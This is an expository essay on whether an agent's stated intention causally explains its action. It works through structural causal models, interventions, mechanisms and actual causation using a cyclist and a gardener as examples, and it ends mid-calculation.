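# Whether an agent's declared intention causally explains its actions

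## What it would mean for a stated intention to cause an action

A declared intention is an agent's statement of what it will do or of its aim in acting. People make such statements in promises, travel plans and court testimony, and programs built on language models now produce them too, often a few lines before acting. Listeners rely on these statements, mostly with good results. But a statement can reliably predict an action without helping to cause it, just as a barometer reading can predict a storm. Philosophers, psychologists and statisticians have developed fairly exact ways of asking whether a declared intention caused the action that followed.

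On Monday evening Ruth tells a colleague, "I will cycle to work tomorrow," and on Tuesday morning she does. She may have cycled because she said she would. She may have cycled because she intended to, and would have done so even if she had said nothing. Or something else may have caused her to cycle, and neither her statement nor her intention made a difference.

### The intention, the words and the ride

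An intention is the state of being settled on doing something, or the aim for which someone does it. The declaration is the sentence Ruth speaks, an event with a time and place that other people can hear. The action is the ride. In *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) distinguishes two ways a sentence like Ruth's can turn out false. Ruth may be lying, in which case she never had the intention. Or she may mean what she says but oversleep and miss the ride. An intention can also exist before the person has done anything to carry it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes a reviewer who intends to write a book review but hasn't yet opened the book.

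Some philosophers hold that to intend an action is already to be under way with it, however feebly, so Ruth's Monday intention would be the earliest stretch of her Tuesday ride. That would be awkward for any causal claim, since a cause must be distinct from its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises the good objection that a person can plan to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, even though there is no preparatory step for her to have begun. It seems safe to treat Ruth's intention and her ride as distinct, at least when a night separates them.

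"I will cycle to work tomorrow" may express an intention or a forecast, and the grammar is the same for both. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, distinguishes the two by how the speaker answers when asked why. A student who announces that he is going to fail an exam may answer that he has failed all the others, which is evidence that he will fail, or that he wants to annoy his parents, which is a reason to fail. If Ruth answers "I always end up cycling on Tuesdays", she is forecasting her own behaviour much as her colleague might. An honest expression of intention can be a worse guide to what someone will do than a forecast, because a person may intend to post the bills on the way to work but, knowing how forgetful she is, not believe that she will.

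Mele (2018), in *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism*, calls an intention proximal if it is about what to do right away, such as answering a knock at the door, and distal if it is about what to do later, such as writing a blurb for a friend's book tomorrow. Ruth's intention on Monday evening is distal. When she has her helmet on and a hand on the saddle, she has a proximal intention to set off. The distal intention can cause the ride only if it lasts the night and gives rise to the proximal one, perhaps after prompting her to pump up the tyres. She need not have decided anything to have either intention. For Mele, deciding is the momentary act of forming an intention, and it happens only when there is uncertainty about what to do. He unlocks his office door intentionally each morning, for example, without deciding to.

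The timing of the declaration also matters, because only one made before the action could have caused it. When Ruth says at lunch on Tuesday, "I cycled because I wanted the exercise," the ride is already over, so her statement is at best evidence of what caused it. She may have correctly named the aim that did, or she may be sincerely wrong. Speaks mentions self-deception, in which a person has false beliefs about why he acted.

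### Four arrangements that fit the same record

Suppose the colleague keeps a tally for a year and finds that Ruth nearly always cycles when she says she will, and rarely does otherwise. At least four causal arrangements would produce that tally. In the graphs below, an arrow runs from a cause to its direct effect.

*The declaration as report.* One arrow runs from the intention to the declaration and another from the intention to the action:

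declaration ← intention → action

Ruth's intention to cycle causes her to say so when her colleague asks, and it also causes her to set out in the morning. Her statement does not cause the ride. There may be a further step between the intention and the statement, since a speaker usually has to be aware of an intention in order to report it. Mele points out that if a person's consciousness of her intention leads her to say what she is about to do, then that consciousness is among the causes of a physical event, the utterance. This leaves open whether it is also among the causes of the action she reports.

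*The declaration as cause.* Here the arrows form a chain:

intention → declaration → colleague's expectation → action

Having told a colleague her plan, Ruth would be embarrassed to turn up by car. The colleague's expectation is a mediator, a variable on the path from cause to effect. The mediator could also be Ruth's own expectation. The philosopher David Velleman has held that intentions are expectations about oneself that one is moved to fulfil, and such a tendency could lead a speaker to do what she said she would. Michael Bratman objected that this tendency would apply too widely, because people would be just as strongly moved to fulfil the belief that they are about to trip over a step. Anyone who favours this explanation therefore needs to say why people are moved to fulfil some expectations about themselves and not others.

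*A common cause.* A third factor produces both the words and the ride:

declaration ← habit → action

Ruth has cycled on most dry days for ten years. Her habit and a dry forecast lead her to say on Monday that she will cycle on Tuesday, and they also lead her to the bicycle shed on Tuesday before she has thought about it. She may also have an intention, but here it is only another effect of the habit and causes nothing. The causal graph is a fork, with arrows running from a common cause to both the statement and the action. The graph has the same shape when the statement reports an intention, except that the common cause is the intention instead of the habit. A finding that the words had no effect therefore does not count against the intention, because it fits both cases.

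*The declaration fitted to a settled act.* A court has suspended Ruth's driving licence, and no bus runs to her office. She will be cycling tomorrow in any case. She knows this, and since she would rather not mention the court she says, "I will cycle to work tomorrow, I want the exercise." The suspension leads to the ride, and it also leads, through Ruth's knowledge of what she is going to do, to a sentence that she composes to suit:

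action ← licence suspended → knowledge of the coming act → declaration

She does intend to cycle, but the aim she declares is not a cause of her cycling. When she gives the reason only at lunch on Tuesday, the graph can be even simpler, with one arrow from the action to the declaration.

These are pure cases, and mixtures are probably common. Ruth's intention could cause the ride directly and also by leading her to announce it, which would make backing out embarrassing.

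### Equations and interventions

No length of tally will sort these out, because all four yield the same association. Causal inference, in the definition that *Causal Inference* (2025) gives, is the science of understanding the consequences of interventions, and it needs assumptions that go beyond association. A structural causal model is a way of writing such assumptions down. In the version that Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, take over from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a model has four components:

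- the variables of interest, which they call endogenous;
- background factors, also called exogenous variables, which stand for everything outside the model;
- one function for each variable of interest, which computes its value from its direct causes and its background factor;
- a probability distribution for each background factor.

For Ruth, let I, D and A stand for the intention, the declaration and the action, each with the value 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not. The arrangement in which her words are a report then has these equations:

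I = f₁(U₁)

D = f₂(I, U₂)

A = f₃(I, U₃)

U₁ might include the weather forecast, U₂ whether anybody asks about her plans, and U₃ punctures and dead alarm clocks. In each equation, the right side determines the left. The important assumption is that the words make no difference once the intention is in place, which is why D does not appear in the equation for A. If the words are the cause, the last equation becomes A = f₃(D, U₃). If habit is the cause, a new variable H replaces I in the equations for both D and A.

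If a modeller leaves out habit, it becomes what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) calls a latent common cause. The background factors for the words and the ride will then tend to vary together, so the graph needs a double-headed arrow between the words and the ride. A modeller who omits that arrow is making a substantive claim that no hidden common cause exists.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable X from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. In the equations, it replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the graph, it removes the arrows that point into X. Applying do(D = 1) to Ruth makes her say the sentence whatever she intends. If her words are only a report, the equation for A still contains only I and U₃, so the intervention does not affect whether the ride happens.

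This gives two probabilities that are easy to confuse. P(A = 1 | D = 1) is how often Ruth cycles on the days when she says of her own accord that she will. P(A = 1 | do(D = 1)) is how often she would cycle if something made her say it every evening. When her words are a report and the background factors are independent of one another, the two work out as follows:

P(A = 1 | D = 1) = P(A = 1 | I = 1) × P(I = 1 | D = 1) + P(A = 1 | I = 0) × P(I = 0 | D = 1)

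P(A = 1 | do(D = 1)) = P(A = 1 | I = 1) × P(I = 1) + P(A = 1 | I = 0) × P(I = 0)

The lines differ only in the weights. When Ruth says the sentence unprompted, she usually intends to ride, so the upper line gives the intention a heavy weight. When somebody else makes her say it, the sentence is no evidence of what she intends, and the lower line reduces to P(A = 1), her ordinary rate of cycling. The barometer works the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that when two variables are effects of a common cause, observing one changes the probability of the other, but setting it does not. If instead the words cause the action and share no common cause with it, the two probabilities are equal.

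To carry out do(D = 1) on a real person, the colleague could toss a coin each evening and persuade Ruth to say the sentence on heads and keep silent on tails. Under the philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock's conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets out, the coin alone must determine whether she speaks. The coin must not affect the ride except through her words or share a cause with the ride, and it must leave the ride's other causes unchanged. The most likely problem is that the coin affects the ride by another route. Just as a drug with no effect of its own can seem to work because the act of giving it has a placebo effect, the colleague's request might remind Ruth that she owns a bicycle. She would then ride more often after heads even though the sentence had no effect. Having her say something else about the bicycle on tails would help.

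### Setting the words and setting the intention

The coin changes the words but, if the test is clean, should not change what Ruth means to do. Changing her intention, do(I), is a different test and can give a different answer. In the table, "the intention" is the one she declares, which for the suspended driver is to get exercise.

| Arrangement | Effect on the ride of setting the words | Effect on the ride of setting the intention |
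|---|---|---|
| Declaration as report | None | Yes |
| Declaration as cause | Yes | Yes, but only by way of the words |
| Common cause | None | None |
| Declaration fitted to a settled act | None | None |

The common mistake is to test the effect of either the statement or the intention and then draw a conclusion about the other. If making people say "I will cycle" doesn't change how much they cycle, their intentions may still be the full cause of their cycling. If they cycle more, this shows that making the statement had an effect, but their private intentions might not have led to any cycling without it.

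Neither test separates the bottom two rows. When an agent gives its reasons after acting, an investigator can also set the action and see whether the explanation changes to match. Suppose somebody makes Ruth travel by car on Tuesday, and by lunch she is explaining that she wanted a dry journey. If her explanation changes to suit whatever she has just done, it was fitted to the action afterwards. When the agent declares its intention in advance, no test on the words, the intention and the ride alone can separate the two rows, so the investigator has to identify the common cause at the fork.

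Even a well-run test can miss a cause whose effects cancel out. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a cause X that affects Y both directly and through a mediator Z, with Y = aX + cZ and Z = bX. If a = −bc, the two effects cancel, and no intervention on X alone changes Y, although X is a direct cause of it. Suppose that Ruth's resolve to cycle makes her more likely to do it, but also leads her to announce the plan to admiring colleagues, whose praise leaves her content to stay in bed. Strengthening her resolve might then make no difference to whether she cycles. To detect the direct effect, someone would have to strengthen her resolve while keeping her from announcing the plan.

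Setting an intention is also much harder than setting words. Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, argues that interventions on psychological states are likely to be "fat-handed", changing several variables at once, and "soft", nudging a variable without fixing its value. A leaflet on heart disease might strengthen Ruth's intention to cycle, but it might also frighten her and put her off driving, and it would leave plenty of other readers with no intention to cycle. Part of the difficulty may be conceptual, since most philosophers of action agree that to intend something is, in some sense, to want it, so nobody could produce the intention without the wanting. According to Kaiserman (2018), in *Interventionism and mental surgery*, the philosopher John Campbell has claimed that the interventionist account needs amending before it can apply to psychology,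 because it requires interventions to be surgical. A perfectly surgical intervention on Ruth's intention would cut it off from all its usual causes, including her reasons for cycling.

Compagno and Zennaro go further and object to representing an intention as a separate variable. Their example is a person who turns on a heater because of the room's temperature, which the heater then changes. Adding the intention as a variable between temperature and heater creates a cycle in the graph, which standard models forbid. They accept that dating the variables removes the cycle, but this requires observations at more than one time. In Ruth's case the variables are already dated, since her intention on Monday depends on the exercise she expects and her ride on Tuesday provides the exercise she gets. Compagno and Zennaro also object that such a variable reduces the agent to one more mechanism in the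 system. That is a fair description, and a loss for anyone who wants to model what it is to act for a goal. It does little harm if the aim is to find out whether Ruth's state of mind on Monday made a difference to her journey on Tuesday. But showing that it made a difference supports only part of a causal claim, because the model doesn't describe the steps by which one led to the other.

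## Why a causal claim needs both a difference made and a mechanism

Suppose the coin test shows that Ruth cycles more often after evenings when the coin makes her say that she will. Saying so evidently makes a difference, but the colleague still doesn't know how a statement on Monday evening leads Ruth to cycle on Tuesday morning. Philosophers disagree about whether a causal claim is fundamentally about the difference or about the connecting steps. Either way, investigators usually benefit from looking for evidence of both, because each kind reveals mistakes that the other doesn't.

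### Dependence and production

In *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, Woodward sorts recent accounts of causation into two families. In difference-making accounts, a cause must make a difference to its effect compared with some alternative. David Lewis expressed this with counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened otherwise. In the simplest version, Ruth's words caused the ride if she would not have cycled in the most similar possible world where she kept silent. Woodward's own account and Pearl's causal models also belong to this family, but they use an intervention on the words instead of the most similar world.

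In causal process accounts, which Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe developed, one event causes another if a continuous process runs between them and carries a conserved quantity such as energy or momentum. The standard example is one billiard ball striking another, and it doesn't matter what would have happened without the first ball. Mechanists, a related group, look for an organised system of parts and activities. Ghiara (2022), in *Taking the Russo-Williamson thesis seriously in the social sciences*, observes that Salmon's kind of process is hard to find in social life, where much of what happens depends on values and beliefs, which nobody can express as physical quantities. Sound waves carry energy from Ruth's mouth to the colleague's ear, but she would have used about as much energy to say "I will drive".

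In *Two Concepts of Causation*, the philosopher Ned Hall argues that "cause" covers two relations. One is dependence, where the effect would not have occurred without the cause. The other is production, where the cause helps bring the effect about, which Hall finds much harder to define. In his main example, Suzy is flying a bomber to its target while Billy escorts her in a fighter. Hundreds of miles away, Billy shoots down a pilot called Enemy, who would otherwise have shot Suzy down. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but nothing passes from Billy to Suzy, who never knows anything happened. Hall calls this double prevention, because Billy prevents something that would have prevented the bombing.

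If dependence is enough for causation, then Billy's shot caused the bombing. Hall shows that this clashes with three other principles:

- *Locality.* A continuous series of steps connects a cause to its effect. No such series connects Billy's shot to the bombing. Adding Enemy's failures to attack doesn't fill the gap, since they need not lie anywhere along the route Suzy actually flew.
- *Intrinsicness.* The character of the process itself, together with the laws of nature, determines what caused what. But whether the bombing depended on Billy's shot turns on what orders Enemy's base would have sent him.
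- *Transitivity.* A cause of a cause is a cause. Enemy's alarm clock got him out of bed in time for Billy to shoot him, so it would have to count as a cause of the bombing.

Hall accepts these principles as truths about production, and concludes that dependence is a separate relation for which they fail.

A declaration can work by double prevention, which means preventing something that would have prevented the action. Suppose the colleague drives past Ruth's house and would have phoned at seven on Tuesday to offer her a lift, which she would have accepted. Because Ruth has said she will cycle, the colleague doesn't phone. Her cycling therefore depends on the declaration, and the coin test would reveal this, since after tails Ruth goes by car. But the declaration does nothing to Ruth herself. She doesn't think of it again, and she cycles exactly as she would if she had no colleague. Anyone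 who concluded from the test that announcing a plan strengthens a person's resolve would have the mechanism wrong, even though the declaration did make a difference.

Philosophers dispute whether such cases are causation. Woodward thinks they are, and points to the bacterium *E. coli*, in which lactose switches on the production of an enzyme by disabling something that was blocking it. No energy or force passes from the lactose to the enzyme, yet biologists treat the relationship as causal. Skow (2023), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, holds that stopping something that is already preventing the effect is causation, but stopping something that has yet to begin is not. On that view the lactose is a cause and Billy's shot is not. Ruth's sentence wouldn't be a cause either, unless the colleague had been driving her to work every day until she spoke up. There may be no single right answer.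 Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, reviews the main theories, including both families, and concludes that none completely reduces causation to something else, though some complement one another.

### What it takes to establish a cause

If dependence and production can come apart, evidence of one isn't automatically evidence of the other. Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argued that medical researchers rely on both, and their claim became known as the Russo-Williamson thesis. As Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, formulates it, anyone who wants to establish a causal claim in medicine normally needs to establish two things:

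- that the supposed cause and effect are "appropriately correlated";
- that there is a mechanism which explains instances of the effect by way of the cause, and which can account for the correlation.

This thesis is about how people establish causal claims, not what causation is, so followers of Lewis and of Salmon could both accept it. A correlation is appropriate if it remains after the investigator has allowed for every plausible confounder, such as Ruth's habit. The investigator must also establish that a mechanism exists, but need not know its details. A claim is established when the evidence for it is good enough that the claim itself can be used as evidence in later inquiries. Williamson allows that an established claim may still be false. He suggests that researchers had established that stress was the principal cause of stomach ulcers before further work showed that it wasn't.

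Williamson includes "normally" because there are two kinds of exception. A cause may not be correlated with its effect if the effect would have happened anyway. And when the cause is an absence, such as Ruth saying nothing, there may be no actual mechanism linking it to its effect.

The argument for requiring a mechanism is that causation is only one of many ways a correlation can arise. Williamson lists more than a dozen, several of which could affect the colleague's tally. If the colleague checks the bicycle shed only on mornings after Ruth has announced a ride, the tally will omit her unannounced rides. If Ruth grows more talkative during the year as the mornings grow lighter, her announcements and rides will increase together for unrelated reasons. The two variables might also overlap in meaning. If the colleague records how often Ruth "keeps her word", a correlation is guaranteed because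 she can't keep her word without giving it, so the correlation is no evidence about whether giving her word affects what she does.

Medical researchers apply this standard. When the International Agency for Research on Cancer assessed mobile phones, a large study had found a correlation between the heaviest use and certain cancers, and a large Swedish study had similar results, but the evidence for a mechanism was weak. According to Williamson, the agency therefore judged chance or bias the most likely explanation and treated causation as neither established nor ruled out.

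Evidence of a mechanism also has limits, because a cause can affect the same outcome in opposing ways. Ruth's resolve did this when it also won her the praise that kept her in bed. In Woodward's example, birth control pills can raise the risk of thrombosis directly and lower it by preventing pregnancy. Someone who had traced only one of these routes could be wrong about the overall effect. Similarly, a psychologist might correctly show that announcing a plan makes people anxious about letting others down, without knowing whether announcing plans leads to more action or less.

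The two kinds of evidence are also harder to separate than the thesis suggests. Greenhalgh (2026), in *Adding a ‘+’ to ‘EBM’ Is Insufficient and Misleading*, defends an argument by Phyllis Illari and Federica Russo that every correlational study relies on assumptions about mechanisms. Her example is a trial of folic acid for preventing neural tube defects. The neural tube closes by about the twenty-eighth day of gestation, often before a woman knows she is pregnant, so the researchers started the supplement before conception. A trial that started it at the first antenatal visit would have found no effect, however many women took part. A trial of declarations could fail in the same way. If Ruth cycles to avoid embarrassment in front of the colleague, having her announce the ride to a stranger on a train will have no effect, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that announcements don't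 matter.

### Whether one kind of evidence can be enough

Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, argues that the thesis is ambiguous in several ways, and she endorses two weaker versions and rejects the stronger ones. She distinguishes the type of evidence from what the evidence is about. A thesis that demands a special type of study, such as laboratory work, is stronger than one that demands only evidence about a mechanism, from any kind of study. Ghiara cites Illari's example of biologists who used repeated trials with chemical mutagens to work out how the genetic code operates. Illari also asks which mechanism the evidence has to concern, and how much of it an investigator needs. Requiring a complete account of the steps would rule out most of what medicine knows, but it is fairly easy to provide some evidence that the steps exist.

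Even the weaker demand may be too strong. By 1962 Britain's Royal College of Physicians had concluded from population studies that smoking causes lung cancer, before anyone had confirmed how. A defender of the thesis can reply that those studies were consistent enough to establish that some mechanism existed as well. That reply saves the thesis, but it lets the same evidence establish both the difference made and the mechanism. The philosopher Donald Gillies would instead require only that the mechanism be plausible given general background knowledge. Fiorentino and Dammann, writing as epidemiologists in *Evidence, Illness, and Causation*, accept that the two kinds of evidence together are often sufficient for a causal claim but deny that both are necessary.

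In some alleged cases, too, a mechanism was enough without a correlation. Claveau (2012), in *The Russo-Williamson Theses in the social sciences*, examined research on how institutions affect unemployment and found that one of three causal claims rested on mechanistic evidence alone. Rosa Runhardt, a philosopher of social science, gives the example of Joe Biden's election in 2020. She connects it by a chain of events to the continuation of Title 42, a rule that allowed the rapid expulsion of migrants, even though his election made its continuation less likely. Shan and Williamson (2025), in *Responses to criticisms*, reply that the rule continued despite the election, so the election was not a cause. They point out that nobody could sensibly have voted for Biden to keep the rule. This is convincing as a point about policy, but the question of whether a cause can make its own effect less likely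 comes up again with single events.

For declared intentions, Gillies's version of the requirement is almost too easy to meet. Anyone can think of a plausible way for an announcement to affect what a person does, and an equally plausible way for a habit to produce both the announcement and the action. Evidence that favours one mechanism over another is more useful, and researchers often get it by asking people why they acted. Ghiara describes a study of migration from Mexico to the United States by the sociologists Filiz Garip and Asad Asad. They first analysed data on 92,527 people and found that people were more likely to migrate if others in their household or community had done so. They then interviewed 138 people to find out why, and in 129 of the interviews migrants and their relatives mentioned help from others with crossing the border or finding work. This is good evidence if the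 interviewees knew the actual reasons for migrating. But stated reasons cannot be independent evidence of the mechanism when the question is whether stated reasons are accurate.

### Two models with the same record

A record of words and actions can leave a lot open, as an invented example shows. Let C be 1 on days when Ruth intends to cycle, meaning that she has committed herself to it, and 0 on other days. C is 1 with probability 0.5. Let S be 1 if she says she will cycle and 0 if she doesn't, and suppose that S matches C with probability 0.9.

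In model one, the ride depends only on the commitment. Ruth cycles with probability 0.8 if C = 1 and 0.2 if C = 0. Because C is as likely to be 1 as 0, a day when she says she will cycle is a day of real commitment with probability 0.9, so

P(act | S = 1) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

P(act | S = 0) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

If someone else decides what she says, her words don't affect the probability that she cycles, which stays at her usual rate of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

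In model two, the commitment affects what Ruth says, and the ride depends only on what she says. She cycles with probability 0.74 if S = 1 and 0.26 if S = 0. The two models give different predictions only under intervention. Without intervention, both lead the colleague to expect that a thousand days will include 370 rides that Ruth announced, 130 rides that she didn't, 130 announcements with no ride, and 370 days with neither.

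| Probability that Ruth cycles | Model one | Model two |
|---|---|---|
| When she says of her own accord that she will | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| When she says nothing of her own accord | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Under do(S = 1) | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Under do(S = 0) | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Under do(C = 1) | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Under do(C = 0) | 0.20 | 0.31 |

Setting Ruth's commitment, C, changes whether she rides in both models, so a test on C alone would not easily distinguish them. A private diary in which she honestly recorded each night whether she was committed would help more, because it would identify the days when she is committed but says nothing. There are about 50 of these in the thousand days. Under model one she would cycle on 40 of them, and under model two on 13.

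Suppose Ruth said she would cycle on a particular Tuesday, and did. Even if the colleague learns that model two is correct, it remains open whether she would have cycled had she kept quiet. Assume that declaring never prevents her from cycling. She cycles on 26 per cent of days when silent, so on 26 per cent of days she would cycle whether or not she spoke. On another 26 per cent she wouldn't cycle in either case, and on the remaining 48 per cent she would cycle only if she had said so. Since she spoke and cycled, this Tuesday belongs to the first or third group, which together make up 74 per cent of days. The probability that she would not have cycled without speaking is therefore 0.48/0.74, or about 0.65.

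Pearl calls this quantity the probability of necessity. It is higher than 0.48, the average effect of declaring, because we know she cycled, which rules out the days when she would not have cycled whether or not she declared. Its value also depends on the assumption that declaring never puts her off cycling. If it sometimes does, then she took some of her silent rides because she was silent. That leaves fewer days on which she would have cycled regardless, so the probability of necessity is higher, possibly as high as 1. In model one the probability is zero. A colleague who had only the tally could not tell whether Ruth's announcement on Monday was irrelevant to her ride or probably necessary for it.

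### What caused this particular ride

The calculation equates causing the ride with being necessary for it. Hitchcock (2007) describes this simple account of causation between particular events, on which one event causes another if and only if the second would not have happened without the first. The account fails in cases of pre-emption, where a backup would produce the effect if the actual cause did not. In an example from Björnsson's *How effects depend on their causes, why causal transitivity fails*, you press the button for a lift that I would have called if you hadn't. Your pressing the button makes the lift stop, though it would have stopped anyway.

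Suppose that Ruth's sister wants her to get more exercise and plans to hide the car keys if Ruth goes to bed without promising anyone to cycle in the morning. The sister overhears Ruth promise a colleague that she will cycle, so she leaves the keys where they are. In the morning Ruth thinks of the colleague's face, and cycles. If Ruth had promised nothing, she would still have cycled, because her sister would have hidden the keys. It still seems plain that her promise caused the ride.

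Lewis's first solution was to count something as a cause if a chain of dependence leads from it to the effect. By Tuesday morning the keys are on their hook and the sister is asleep, so the ride depends on the colleague's expectation, which depends on what Ruth said. This solution doesn't cover every case. In Björnsson's example, John and Jill throw pebbles at a window. Jill's arrives first and breaks it, and John's flies through the hole. The breaking doesn't depend on Jill's pebble at any point before the glass breaks, because John's is close behind. Lewis revised his theory twice more to deal with such examples, and Björnsson finds counterexamples to each version.

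The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl keep the but-for test but allow other variables to stay as they actually were while it is carried out on the model. In the version of their definition that Halpern published in 2015, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if

- X = x and the outcome both happened;
- there is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if they keep their actual values and an intervention changes X, the outcome no longer happens;
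- X = x includes nothing superfluous, which matters when X stands for several events together.

For Ruth, let D be the declaration, E the colleague's expectation, K the hiding of the keys and A the ride. Then E = D, K = 1 − D, and A = 1 if either E or K is 1. If D changes to 0, K becomes 1 and Ruth still cycles. But if D changes to 0 while K stays at its actual value of 0, E and A are both 0. Ruth's declaration is therefore an actual cause of the ride, because she would not have cycled if she had stayed silent and the keys had still not been hidden.

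The same example bears on Shan and Williamson's reply to Runhardt. If hiding the keys always works, and embarrassment works only seven times in ten, then speaking to the colleague makes Ruth less likely to cycle. Yet on this Tuesday, speaking to the colleague caused her to cycle. A cause can therefore lower the chance of its effect, at least when there is a backup. Williamson's "normally" could exempt such cases from the thesis, but the fact that something lowered the chance of an outcome does not by itself prove that it didn't cause the outcome.

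Halpern and Pearl's definition has trouble with switches. In another example, which Björnsson takes from Hall, someone switches a train from track A to track B, and the tracks rejoin before the station. Most people deny that the switching caused the train to arrive. But if D is the switching, E the train's running on track B, K its running on track A and A its arrival, the equations are the same as those for Ruth and the car keys, so the definition must also count the switching as a cause of the arrival. Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that this is a general problem for counterfactual accounts of actual causation, because the strategy that handles pre-emption correctly gives the wrong answer for switches.

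These equations alone do not capture the difference between the cases, and it is not settled what does. One possible explanation is that the mechanisms differ. Embarrassment and missing keys are separate ways of getting Ruth onto a bicycle, whereas the same engine pulls the train along either track. Hall similarly suggests that people see the two journeys as one event with different details. Björnsson objects that people still deny that the switching caused the arrival even when it led workers to dismantle the train, ship it in pieces and reassemble it.

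### Equations and mechanisms

Whether a structural equation describes a mechanism depends partly on what counts as a mechanism. Ghiara reports that some social scientists use the word for any series of intervening variables between a cause and its effect. By that standard, the chain from Ruth's words through the colleague's expectation to the ride is a mechanism, and the equations describe it. Williamson disagrees because he thinks a mechanism is also organised in space and time and across different levels, which a graph of variables and arrows omits. His extreme example is a chimney, which draws smoke out of a room purely because of how its parts are arranged.

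A single equation, such as the one that links Ruth's statement to her ride in model two, is a summary. It gives the probability of a ride for each thing she might say, and would be just as correct if she cycled out of embarrassment, out of a wish to fulfil her own expectation, or because the colleague didn't phone. Adding variables can show more of the mechanism. In Woodward's account, whether one thing directly causes another always depends on which variables are in the model, so an arrow that is direct in a small model becomes a chain in a larger one. In the example of the two pebbles, John and Jill have the same role in a model that includes only the throws and the broken glass. To distinguish them, the modeller has to include a detail of the mechanism, namely which pebble hit the window.

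However many variables the modeller adds, each remaining arrow will still summarise something. Many mechanists conclude that a mechanism must contain activities, such as pushing or persuading, which are more than patterns of dependence. *Mechanistic Causation: Difference-Making Is Enough* (2019) rejects the need for activities as a separate category of thing. Testing a declared intention does not require settling this dispute. A chain of arrows, each of which an investigator could test by intervention, is enough to distinguish embarrassment from a phone call that never came.

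The graph omits details that can matter when circumstances change. Embarrassment influences Ruth because the colleague sits by a window overlooking the car park. If the colleague moves to a different desk, the old equation may no longer hold, and someone who knew only the equation would have no reason to expect this. Williamson regards this as a further advantage of the thesis, since evidence of mechanisms helps researchers judge whether a result from one setting will hold in another. But a mechanism connecting an intention to an action is not enough to make the action intentional. In an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, a climber's intention brings about what he intended, but only by accident.

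### Does the brain leave the intention anything to do?

Neuroscientists could in principle trace Ruth's ride back through her muscles and nerves to events in her brain without needing to mention an intention. The exclusion argument starts from this thought and concludes that the intention does nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) sets out two premises that philosophers have used against the idea of an immaterial soul. The first is that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, and the second is that physical effects are not systematically overdetermined, meaning that they do not routinely have a second, independent cause. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim directed similar reasoning against a much more popular view, on which an intention depends on a brain state without being identical to it. If the brain state was sufficient to move Ruth's legs,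 and the intention is something else, then the intention seems to have contributed nothing to the movement.

Both premises have critics. Physicists have never had to cite a distinctively mental event to explain a physical one, which supports the first premise. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker replies that if the principle casts doubt on explanations that people use successfully every day, we should reject it. The second premise is appealing largely because it would be odd if two independent processes, one in the brain and one in the soul, converged every time anyone acted. But Ruth's intention and her brain state aren't independent, so it is no coincidence that they occur together. One can also avoid the argument by holding that the intention is identical to the brain state.

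Woodward replies using his account of causation, on which the intention caused the ride if the ride would change under an intervention on the intention. It would, because if Ruth intended to drive she would take the car. It makes no difference that some state of her brain was sufficient for what she did. Her intention cannot change unless the brain state that realises it changes too, so nobody could carry out the change imagined in the exclusion argument, where the intention changes, the brain state stays fixed and the ride still happens. Investigators hold other causes fixed to avoid confounding, and in Woodward's view this makes sense only for variables that can vary independently.

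The philosopher Michael Baumgartner used Woodward's definition of an intervention to object to this reply. Under that definition, an intervention must affect the ride only through the thing it sets, as the colleague's coin had to. Whatever changes Ruth's intention also changes her brain state, and the brain state affects her legs by a route that doesn't pass through the intention. So nothing can count as an intervention on her intention, and Woodward's own theory implies that the intention causes nothing. Experimenters already struggle to change intentions without changing anything else, in studies such as Libet's on wrist movements and trials of if-then plans, but Baumgartner's objection would hold even with perfect instruments.

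Woodward then amended the definition so that a change in the underlying brain state no longer disqualifies an intervention on the intention. Baumgartner replied that this allows intentions to be causes but gives no one a way to find out whether they are. For example, one causal graph might have arrows to the ride from both the brain state and the intention, and another might have an arrow only from the brain state. Since the intention never changes without the brain state changing too, every permissible intervention has the same result in both graphs.

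Woodward holds that any two different causal structures differ in what would happen under some intervention. Someone who agrees can reply to Baumgartner that his two graphs describe the same structure, and that there is no further fact about whether the intention or the brain state really moved Ruth's legs. Anyone who agrees with Hall that producing an effect is separate from making a difference to it will find this reply evasive.

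The dispute matters less for choosing between particular explanations of Ruth's ride. If the exclusion argument rules out her intention as a cause, it also rules out her habit, her embarrassment and her expectations, as long as these too depend on brain states without being identical to them. It is therefore no reason to prefer one of them to another. If an investigator found that changing what Ruth intends changes how she travels, even when her habits and her words stay the same, that would count against the view that she cycled out of habit. It would do so even if a neuroscientist described the finding as a difference between brain states.

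## A gardener's stated aim: testing an intention in a structural causal model

Ruth's sentence announced an action, but a declaration can also state an aim, as when Alice says that she waters her plants to make them grow. Changing a person's intention directly is hard, but an investigator can often change what her action would achieve and see whether she still acts. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) bases its definition of intention on this idea and uses Alice as an example. If her plants were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so when she does water them, she intends to make them grow. In general, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too.

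### Guaranteeing the growth

Suppose that growth is worth 10 to Alice and that the effort of watering costs her 2. The plants grow with probability 0.9 if she waters them and 0.3 if she doesn't. Her expected values are

watering: 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7

not watering: 0.3 × 10 = 3

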